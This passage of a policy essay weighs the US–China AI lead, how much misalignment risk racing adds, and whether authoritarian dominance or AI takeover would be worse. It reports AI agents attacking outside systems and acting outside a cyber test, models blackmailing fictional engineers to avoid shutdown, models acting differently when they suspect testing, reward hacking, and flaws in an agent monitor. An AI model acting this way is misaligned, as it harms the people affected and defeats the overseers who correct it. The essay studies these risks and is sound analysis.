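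Safety rules can even lengthen a lead. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they protect unreleased weights, and protections that keep an AI from escaping also stop spies from stealing it. Chips that report their location would help enforce a future agreement, and would be harder to smuggle in the meantime.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

A delay does the most harm if the rival is making an all-out effort to overtake. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is based on a paper in which he and three co-authors make this case.

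Much of their evidence comes from official plans. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI across industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit the government to any particular approach. China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These comparisons suggest a technology whose benefits come gradually as people adopt it, and officials who thought superintelligence was close would probably choose different ones.

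If China wanted superintelligence quickly, it would gather its scarce chips in a few places, and Transformer finds no concerted effort to do so. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Private investors in the United States spent $285.9 billion on AI in a single year, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global.

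Chinese developers' statements are more mixed. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AI must first learn to act in the physical world. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking America, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

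Official plans are good evidence of what the Chinese government wants now, but not of what it would do if it came to believe that superintelligence was close. A secret programme would not appear in them either. A large one would need enormous data centres, though, and Epoch AI's work at Horinger suggests that analysts could find these in satellite images.

Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the government encourages AI in general, but there is little sign of a state-directed race to superintelligence. This weakens the case for a crash programme more than the case for keeping a lead, because a company could build a dangerous model without any national plan, and the government could then take it over. A country that follows closely can also reach superintelligence soon after the leader, even if it never tried to get there first.

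### Who promotes the race story

The paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues also traces how American companies have talked about China. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that attacked a Californian safety-testing bill, claiming it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI later mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules.

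These examples are a good reason to distrust threat estimates from companies that want contracts or fewer rules, but they do not prove the estimates wrong. Epoch AI's index also shows Chinese models a few months behind, though Epoch AI sells neither models nor chips. The story of an AI race took off after China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, so Americans did not invent all of it. Some people and groups that promoted the story had little to gain commercially. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks, funded research groups that helped to shape American chip controls. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder.

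Ding criticizes Anthropic's *2028* scenarios on different grounds. Amodei warned in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 the company had moved the critical date to 2028. Ding objects that the deadline keeps receding while the demand for urgent action stays the same. He also rejects Anthropic's claim that a government could put new AI abilities to military use within weeks. In his research on more than ten general-purpose technologies, adoption was always slow. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of a few months matters little, and export controls may do more harm by pushing China to build its own chip industry.

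Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors sometimes reduces the danger, depending on how much capability matters. Tighter chip controls could make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

A reader of the newsletter replied that Ding hardly considers AI that rapidly improves itself. Ding discusses an experiment in which OpenAI's engineers had AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday clearing up poor output. He infers that reorganising a whole economy or army around AI would take much longer. But a country can use AI to find flaws in an enemy's computer systems without reorganising its economy. Amodei's view that AI has sped up its own development since the summer of 2026, after Ding wrote his essay, also strengthens the objection. Ding's history is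 a better guide to factories and logistics than to hacking or AI research, where a few months could matter much sooner.

Ding's suspicion of Anthropic's motives is reasonable, but commercial interest can also lead companies to play down the threat. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls "misguided". Independent measurements of chips and models are a better way to judge the lead than either company's account of the danger.

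## How much risk speed adds

If every leading American developer stopped for three months, a lead of five to nine months would shrink to between two and six. Whether the pause is worth that loss depends on how much it would reduce the chance that the next models are misaligned.

To decide whether to wait, developers need to know how much waiting would reduce misalignment risk, as well as how high the risk is if they race. Suppose racing carries a 30% risk. An extra year might cut that to 15%, or it might leave the risk unchanged, in which case developers would give up their lead for nothing.

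The benefit of waiting can shrink over time. If the risk starts at 30% and each year of work halves it, the first year removes 15 percentage points, the second 7.5 and the third fewer than four. Each month of waiting still uses up the same amount of the lead. A three-month study at the start would cut the risk to about 25%.

A delay can also postpone a danger without reducing it. If developers build superintelligence in 2028 instead of 2027, they cannot lose control of it in 2027. But if they learn nothing in the meantime, they are just as likely to lose control in the end. The extra year is still worth something to everyone who lives through it.

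### How haste makes an AI less safe

The simplest way to save time is to test less. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 30% chance of seeing no such actions. For a fault that appears in one run in a hundred, a tester would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

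A developer with enough chips can count failures quickly by doing many runs at once, but explaining them takes a long time. Investigators can easily spend three months on a model that its developer replaces in the meantime. In this case, the institute published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic published its assessment of the model's behaviour eleven weeks later. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and the nonprofit METR had tested Mythos 5.2.

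Haste can also lead developers to move chips and staff from safety to capabilities. Outsiders know little about how developers divide their compute. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR planned to check this at Anthropic in 2026, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's safety teams may have had plenty of compute, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

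Competition also gives developers a reason for secrecy, and outsiders cannot correct mistakes they can't see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was further from the threshold than it was.

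Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He worries that if a developer stopped to study a dangerous model, a rival could steal the model or the methods behind it and carry on. The developer would then be afraid to stop when it most needed to. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which could take six to 12 months. He admits that few people share this view. But unlike most delays, this one would protect the lead over China as well as safety, because China would have less to steal.

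### When AI builds its successors

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

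The published part of this estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

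Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason for someone who wants to slow the race, but the redactions also keep other researchers from checking how fast the race is going. The reported speed-up surprised some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

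If the overall pace of progress has doubled, individual researchers must have sped up by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates a speedup of roughly ten times in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both more training compute and better training methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows at its old rate, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because easy discoveries also run out sooner when everyone works faster.

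That figure depends heavily on its assumptions, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Thomas Kwa (2026) infers, more cautiously, that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's staff merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

If the number of reviewers does not grow as fast as the amount of code, each change gets less human attention or another AI checks it, and that AI may share the fault it should be looking for. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Whether a model's odd behaviour reflects a hidden goal is a much less clear-cut question, so AI probably speeds up work on it less than it does capability research. If so, safety work will fall behind capability research even at a company that never cuts its safety budget.

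This process still depends on people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on the company's research as in line with current trends. Ten weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

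### How the models of 2026 behaved

The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, is the year's best-known case of misalignment. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is good evidence that misalignment happens, but weak evidence about how much risk speed adds, because nobody knows whether OpenAI would have avoided it by moving more slowly.

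METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and found weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR had not verified this. A developer in less of a hurry might have found such weaknesses itself. But outsiders with inside access found them in three weeks, so better access may sometimes be more useful than a long delay.

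Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is more capable than its predecessors but harder to assess. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks whose results people can verify. Mythos 5.2 is also better at noticing tests. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's investigators found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would still earn good safety scores. Anthropic had already raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low"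 to "low" in its August risk report, after the year's incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Some safety training seems to carry over to new situations. In earlier research, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this. On one blackmail test, training a model on examples of good behaviour cut the rate from 22% to 15%, but adding the ethical reasoning behind that behaviour cut it to 3%, according to *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*.

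The researchers also trained a model on advising people about ethical dilemmas, a task that looked very different from the test. Three million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and only the advice improved results on a separate audit. This is encouraging because nobody can train an AI in advance on every situation it will meet. But the UK AI Security Institute reported Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions three months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, so Anthropic had not solved the problem.

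### What a year or two would buy

Amodei believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk now, though a pause in 2023 would not have, because researchers can learn more from today's models. He compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in revealing ways, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

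The comparison with 2023 is convincing, because researchers could not have learned much about agents that attack outside systems from models that barely worked as agents. But Amodei gives no figure for how much waiting a year would help. And if waiting becomes more useful as models become more capable, as he argues, the best time to wait is just before they become dangerous, and nobody knows when that will be.

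Amodei's view has changed quickly. Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* that in January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would continue developing AI. Better research opportunities do not remove that obstacle, and he now proposes a three-step coordination plan to deal with it.

Some pessimists think alignment is so hard that an extra year would change little. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that the company had no solution for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one (TMTPost, *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*). Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026, interview *Paul Christiano*).

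One reason for pessimism is that researchers can test their methods only on AI too weak to take over. The first time they try those methods on an AI that could take over, people might be unable to correct a failure. A year of experiments on today's models would give only indirect evidence about whether the methods would work on such an AI. That evidence would still have some value, and developers who learned during that year that their methods were failing would have a chance to stop.

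Optimists can reply that developers are already fixing misalignment as they go. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, found better training methods while Anthropic went on building new models. If every generation's faults are this easy to fix, a delay adds little safety. But Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success with less capable AI could make companies and governments complacent.

Both sides could be right about different systems. Christiano expects that better grading and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, will help for the next few generations of models. For superintelligence, he hopes AI will work out how to align its successors. That plan needs a period when AI can do alignment research but can still be controlled. If progress is twice as fast, the period is half as long, so a delay would probably be most valuable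 during it. A three-month delay now would be more useful for finding faults in the next model.

### Why expert estimates are not added risk

Several researchers have given probabilities relevant to this question, but they were estimating different things. Hubinger's figure is for AI killing everyone. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano's is for a takeover, by which he means that AI systems "call the shots" and people cannot stop them. He thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but his definition does not require it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the chance of a takeover under five plans, from the most serious effort to almost none.

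| Researcher | Outcome | Period and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year, at full speed without precautions | "Significantly more" than 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years, if developers take no proactive steps | Near 50% |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Plan A, the most serious effort | 7% |
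| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Plan E, almost no dedicated effort | 75% |

Hubinger thinks current models pose little risk and worries about superintelligence that emerges from AI improving itself. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports the 10% as the chance without proper safeguards. It gives no comparable figure for slower development, so readers can't subtract one from the other to find how much risk speed adds.

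Christiano comes closest to estimating how much risk speed adds, because his two one-year figures differ mainly in how cautious developers are. But he gives one of them only as "significantly more" than 10%, which could mean 15% or 40%. He also sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Slowing down would push some of that danger into later years, so part of the gap between his figures is risk that is delayed, not avoided. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his three-year figure, which has no counterpart for more cautious developers.

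Greenblatt's estimates differ by 68 percentage points, but speed explains only part of the difference. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has limited compute for reducing the risk, and in Plan E hardly anyone is trying to reduce it. A company could move from Plan E to Plan D by hiring such a team and giving it some compute, without delaying anything.

These are also personal judgements by people who chose to work on the danger. According to Rendall and colleagues, a 2023 survey of a wider group of AI researchers found that 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But an AI can seek power and fail to get it, and the figure does not separate fast development from slow.

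Any estimate of the risk that speed adds depends on the total risk and on an assumption about how much a delay would reduce it. If a year of safety work would halve the risk, a three-month delay would remove 1.6 percentage points from a total of 10%, or 8 points from a total of 50%. If a year would remove only a tenth of the risk, three months would remove about 0.3 or 1.3 points, respectively. The effect of a year of safety work therefore matters at least as much as whether the total is 10% or 50%, and researchers have published far fewer estimates of it.

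## Which outcome is worse: authoritarian control or loss of control

How much added misalignment risk to accept depends on how bad loss of control would be compared with authoritarian dominance. If the two are equally bad, racing makes sense whenever it cuts the chance of dominance by more than it raises the chance of losing control. If loss of control is ten times as bad, racing has to cut the chance of dominance by ten percentage points for every point it adds to the chance of losing control.

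The builders of the first atomic bomb briefly thought they faced a similar choice. In the summer of 1942, according to RealClearHistory's *Truman Unleashes Dawn of Atomic Age* (2017), J. Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who directed atomic research at the University of Chicago, that his group had calculated that an atomic explosion might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air. Compton concluded that if this could really happen, nobody must ever make the bomb. He wrote that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

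Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Compton and Oppenheimer still decided to continue, because Germany might be building a bomb too, and to work out the risk as they went. The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that Compton would have given up only if the chance of vaporising the earth exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected that figure. In a letter quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he wrote that ignition was "simply impossible", because a burning patch of air would always lose energy faster than it produced it.

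Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and researchers' estimates of the danger are tens of thousands of times higher than Compton's limit. But Compton was also comparing extinction with a tyranny that people might have outlived, since Hitler's Reich lasted less than 13 years. If AI can make a tyranny permanent, someone could agree with Compton about the Nazis and still fear an AI-backed dictatorship more than extinction.

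### What each outcome could look like

China could win the AI race without ruling the world. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* distinguishes an AI-enabled conquest of the West from two milder outcomes: China gains wealth and prestige and other countries copy its system, or the Chinese government just becomes safe from overthrow. Panickssery thinks the fear of conquest is unfounded. Whether an authoritarian victory or extinction would be worse is a close question only if that view is wrong and an authoritarian state does dominate other countries.

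A dominant regime might keep repressing people for as long as it lasted, or it might relax once nobody could threaten it. Scott Alexander argues that it would relax in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled superintelligence. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, makes a similar point about torture and censorship in *Extreme power concentration*, but doesn't find it especially convincing because a secure ruler could still act out of spite or fanaticism.

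In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, which killed over 100 million civilians, needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. Most of it was meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. A regime with that ambition would have no reason to soften once it was secure, and might feel free to go further. The Soviet Union and China did become less murderous, as Caplan notes in a post for Econlib (2005), but only after Stalin and Mao died. These examples suggest that new leaders soften a regime more reliably than security does, and AI might allow a leader's wishes to be enforced after his death.

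The worst kind of regime would hurt people deliberately, for revenge, pleasure or some doctrine of punishment. Few rulers would want this for everyone, but one ruler with enough power could do it to a great many people.

Loss of control also covers very different futures. A misaligned AI might kill everyone, either to stop people from interfering with its plans or to take the resources they live on. It might instead leave people alive but make all the important decisions, much as people do for animals in a nature reserve. Or it might have partly good values. A superintelligence that had learned to be "nice", for example, might lock people somewhere safe and keep them in drugged bliss.

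| Outcome | Survival | Welfare | Freedom | Moral progress | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting repression | Most people | Poor to fair | Very little | Very little | Low if AI secures the regime |
| A regime that softens | Most people | Fair to good | Some, but no political power | Slow | Moderate, if leaders change |
| Deliberate cruelty | Many people | Terrible | None | None | Low if AI secures the regime |
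| Extinction | Nobody | None | None | None by people | None |
| Disempowerment with survival | At the AI's discretion | Anything from poor to very good | In private life at most | Possible, but without power to act on it | Very low |
| An AI with partly good values | Probably most people | Possibly excellent | Depends on which values it lacks | Depends on the AI | Very low |

A dictatorship that has softened is clearly better than extinction, and an AI with mostly good values could be better than lasting repression. Authoritarian control and loss of control each cover such a wide range of outcomes that ranking them requires some idea of how likely each outcome is.

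### Whether a tyranny could last for ever

*Stable totalitarianism* is a totalitarian regime that lasts for many thousands of years, or permanently. In an overview, 80,000 Hours attributes the fall of past regimes to outside enemies, resistance at home and the problem of succession. AI could help a ruler overcome all three. Better weapons could defeat foreign rivals, and better surveillance could find dissidents early. If machines did all the work, strikes would no longer put pressure on the ruler. A dictator could also leave the state to an AI that kept pursuing his goals after his death, using error-correcting copies to keep those goals from drifting.

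80,000 Hours nevertheless put the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. It assumed only a 5% chance that a dictator who had the technology and tried to entrench his rule would succeed. In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

These figures are too low for the comparison here, because they start from a world in which no state dominates. 80,000 Hours chose a low number partly because it expected other countries to resist. A state with a decisive advantage in AI would already have overcome most of that resistance. The chance of lock-in after an authoritarian victory could therefore be many times higher than 1%, though nobody has estimated it well. Lock-in would depend on the regime wanting to keep its values fixed and on its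 AI staying loyal through centuries of technical change.

### People alive now and the long future

Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has good reason to agree with Compton. Extinction would kill all eight billion of them, while most would survive under a dictatorship. Life under a repressive government is usually still worth living, and only a regime that made most people's lives worse than death would be worse for them than extinction. Whether the regime lasts a hundred years or a million also matters little on this view, because everyone now alive would die within the first hundred unless medicine greatly extended their lives.

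Counting future people makes the expected loss much larger. Huemer (2020) supposes that humanity lasts another million years with a steady population of eight billion and an average lifespan of 80 years, which gives 100 trillion future lives. At Compton's reported limit of three in a million, the expected loss would be 24,000 people if only those now alive count, but 300 million if Huemer's future people count too.

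By the same arithmetic, a temporary tyranny would be a small loss compared with extinction. A thousand years of totalitarian rule would take up 0.1% of Huemer's million years, so even if life under the regime had no value, extinction would be about a thousand times worse. A permanent tyranny, however, would affect the whole future, as extinction would. People who give great weight to future generations should therefore care a great deal about whether a regime could become permanent.

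Some of them think permanent tyranny would be the worse fate. The philosopher Toby Ord counts an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, such a dystopia could be as bad as extinction or possibly worse. The reasoning is that extinction leaves the future empty, while a tyranny could fill it with suffering. This is a good argument about a permanent, cruel regime, but it doesn't apply to a permanent regime under which most lives are still worth living. That regime would waste much of the future's potential but would still be better than an empty future.

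The weight someone gives to future lives also affects how they rank different misaligned AIs. If an AI killed everyone and then created a flourishing civilisation of digital minds, some people who prioritise the long-term future would consider that a partial success. But the new civilisation would not benefit the people who were killed, and anyone who thinks existing people matter most would not see it as making up for their deaths.

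### Whether a human ruler could be worse than an AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that people may be too quick to assume that a human ruler would be the lesser evil. He compares an AI that seizes the world for itself with a person or small group that uses AI to seize it.

He first argues that current AI models behave better than most people by human moral standards. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from both. Developers, by contrast, reward their models for seeming helpful, honest and harmless, and can watch a model's behaviour and reasoning far more closely than any society can watch a person's.

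Davidson compares the people and AIs that would take over the world, because an average person or AI wouldn't. If one potential ruler in ten is cruel, and cruel people are nine times as likely as the rest to seize power, half of those who seize it will be cruel. Davidson expects this selection effect to be strong in practice, because a person willing to take over the world is likely to be unusually self-obsessed and callous. Such a person might also be sadistic or vengeful, traits that an AI would have little reason to develop. He grants that a ruler with total security and endless wealth would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone.

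If an AI seized power, that would also be evidence that its values were bad, because its training must have failed in some way. The failure could be extreme, since we know much less about AI values than human ones. Davidson thinks this should worry us only moderately. An AI's willingness to accept correction, which researchers call corrigibility, is the main thing that keeps it from seizing power, and a developer might fail to make an AI corrigible but still give it mostly good values. Davidson also doubts that those values would be alien, because he expects people and AI systems to divide the world into similar concepts.

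Davidson adds that an AI able to take over would probably be competent enough to avoid enormous blunders, such as mishandling threats from other powerful agents, though a human ruler could also avoid them by taking an AI's advice. Overall, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

His main doubt is about how developers will train future models. If training consists mostly of long, automatically scored tasks, it may instil a drive to finish tasks and use resources efficiently more than it instils concern for people. An AI like that could fill the future with activity that has almost no value to anyone.

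Readers raised several objections when *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* appeared on the forum LessWrong. Evan Hubinger thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard. He expected developers to train AI more by rewarding results, which would make alignment harder. He thought harder alignment would make an AI takeover more likely, and the AI's values worse if one happened.

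Another reader doubted that today's good behaviour is much evidence of an AI's goals, because any sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals were. Good behaviour earns a high score and keeps the AI safe until it can act freely. This is a serious problem for the first step of Davidson's argument. Kindness to the powerless is good evidence of a person's character, but nobody has yet seen how a superintelligence treats people it no longer needs.

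The readers disagreed most about extinction. One argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas many goals an AI might acquire by accident would lead it to kill everyone. This reader added that even a tyrant needs some people alive, because people want love, admiration or obedience from others. A critic answered that every ruler so far has needed other people, and that Hitler might plausibly have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an obedient machine. The first reader replied that even then the survivors' descendants might build something better, which would be impossible after extinction.

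Others made the related point that human rulers can die or change their minds. Someone objected that a ruler with a superintelligence would ask it how to stay in power forever. That makes recovery less likely, but the ruler would have to want permanent power and succeed in securing it, while a misaligned superintelligence would be hard to remove from the start.

Davidson's argument is most persuasive about the worst case, because humans are more prone to deliberate torture than AIs are. It is less persuasive about survival, and it fits China imperfectly. Davidson has in mind a usurper who sets out to take over the world, while a Chinese victory would give more power to people who already govern a country. Party politics may reward ruthlessness, but not everyone who rises through it would seize the whole world.

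One reader points out that safety work makes a difference in near misses, where developers almost align an AI but fail. This matters a great deal for racing, because an AI that another three months of study would have fixed is more likely than most misaligned AIs to share some human values. If racing causes a loss of control that more safety work would have prevented, the harm may therefore be smaller than average. But a near miss isn't always milder, since an AI that cares about keeping people alive but misunderstands what they want could be worse than one that ignores them.

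### A future led by the Chinese Communist Party

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, OscarD (2025) tries to judge the Chinese case directly. Taking a fairly utilitarian view, he tentatively expects average welfare to be fairly high. With superintelligence, central planners could avoid catastrophes such as the Great Leap Forward. The party might also allow somewhat more personal freedom, since it could stop violent rebels with tiny drones and would have less need to police everyone else's thoughts. He admits that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed in this way, even when firmly in power.

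OscarD still thinks most of the possible value would be lost. People have gradually extended moral concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and he expects the best futures to depend on further moral changes like these, perhaps including concern for digital minds. A few party leaders with permanent power would be less likely to discover new moral ideas or act on them. Over a future that spans the universe, the difference in value between a "pretty good" outcome and an excellent one could be enormous. He blames the system of government more than Chinese culture, and points to Taiwan, which shares much of that culture but is far more liberal.

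This conclusion depends heavily on giving weight to the long-term future. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could accept every step of the argument and conclude that a Chinese-led future would be tolerable. OscarD acknowledges that people who highly value freedom for its own sake would judge such a future more harshly than he does.

The replies to his essay show how uncertain these judgements are. Wei Dai, whose family has its own history with the party, was torn but thought he might slightly prefer a future led by China. He observed that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West, and a superintelligence could put such a belief into practice. David Althaus replied with a survey in which 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently supported creating something like hell for people who deserve it, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Dai suspected that the Chinese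 sample contained more careless answers. Even a perfect survey would reveal little about the handful of people who would control the AI, but the figures make the risk of deliberate cruelty harder to dismiss in either country.

So far, the comparison has assumed that the Chinese government could control its AI. An essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026 argues that it might do so better than the American government because the Communist Party is obsessed with control. The party would see a rogue superintelligence as a rival for power, and it is used to placing officials inside companies to watch for threats. The essay adds that Beijing has turned down Nvidia's H200 chips and publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI, which suggests that it does not put AI development above all other goals.

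The chip decision is weak evidence, since it also protects China's own chip industry. Fear of losing power gives the party a strong motive to restrain AI. A reader of OscarD's essay noted that Geoffrey Hinton left a meeting with a Politburo member believing that China was more likely to act than the United States. But the party can stop a dangerous model only if someone reports the danger. The LessWrong essay concedes that officials under pressure to win might hide a fault, as Soviet officials did before Chernobyl, and that anyone who warned the public would risk punishment.

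OscarD expects misalignment to be more likely if China leads. Fewer people in China work on alignment, and because the United States is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow and both countries would be rushing. If he is right, a Chinese victory could also end in loss of control. This risk would make a Chinese victory worse than the cases of aligned authoritarian AI suggest, but the extra harm would come from misalignment rather than Chinese rule.

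### The realistic alternative

How much worse an authoritarian future would be also depends on what racing would bring instead, and nobody knows what an American-led future would be like. Katzke and Futerman argue that even a controlled superintelligence would probably undermine American democracy by concentrating power.

In the LessWrong debate *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, defenders of the United States pointed to its courts, free press and elections, which give people several chances to change course before anything becomes permanent. They also cited the repression in Xinjiang and Beijing's secrecy about the origins of COVID, which suggests that the world might not hear about early warning signs from Chinese AI. But one participant expected American billionaires to keep most of the wealth from AGI and thought China would share it more fairly. Another replied that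 Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism". The American advantage in correcting mistakes seems more important than present differences in welfare policy, if American institutions survive the arrival of superintelligence.

One participant objected to the question itself, arguing that policymakers rarely choose between American and Chinese AGI and are more likely to choose between an American lead of six to 12 months and one of three to six. Losing a few months of lead would do much less harm than permanent Chinese rule, unless those months determine who dominates.

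The illustrative scores below show how much the alternative matters. Extinction scores 0, the best realistic future scores 100, and futures worse than extinction score below 0. Loss of control here means extinction, and the harm of each outcome is how far its score falls below that of the American-led future.

| View | American-led future | Authoritarian future | Harm of authoritarian dominance | Harm of loss of control | Loss of control compared with dominance |
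|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments would provide decent lives | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 3 times as bad |
| Lock-in would waste most of the future | 90 | 10 | 80 | 90 | 1.1 times as bad |
| The regime would be permanent and cruel | 90 | −50 | 140 | 90 | 0.6 times as bad |

The first view suits someone who cares mainly about people now alive, expects a dominant China to soften and has doubts about America. The second is close to OscarD's reasoning, if one also assumes that an American-led future would go well. The third is coherent, but it requires a regime that is both permanent and cruel enough to make most people's lives worse than not existing. The Chinese government has shown in Xinjiang that it is willing to repress a minority harshly, but wanting most of humanity to suffer forever would be far more extreme.

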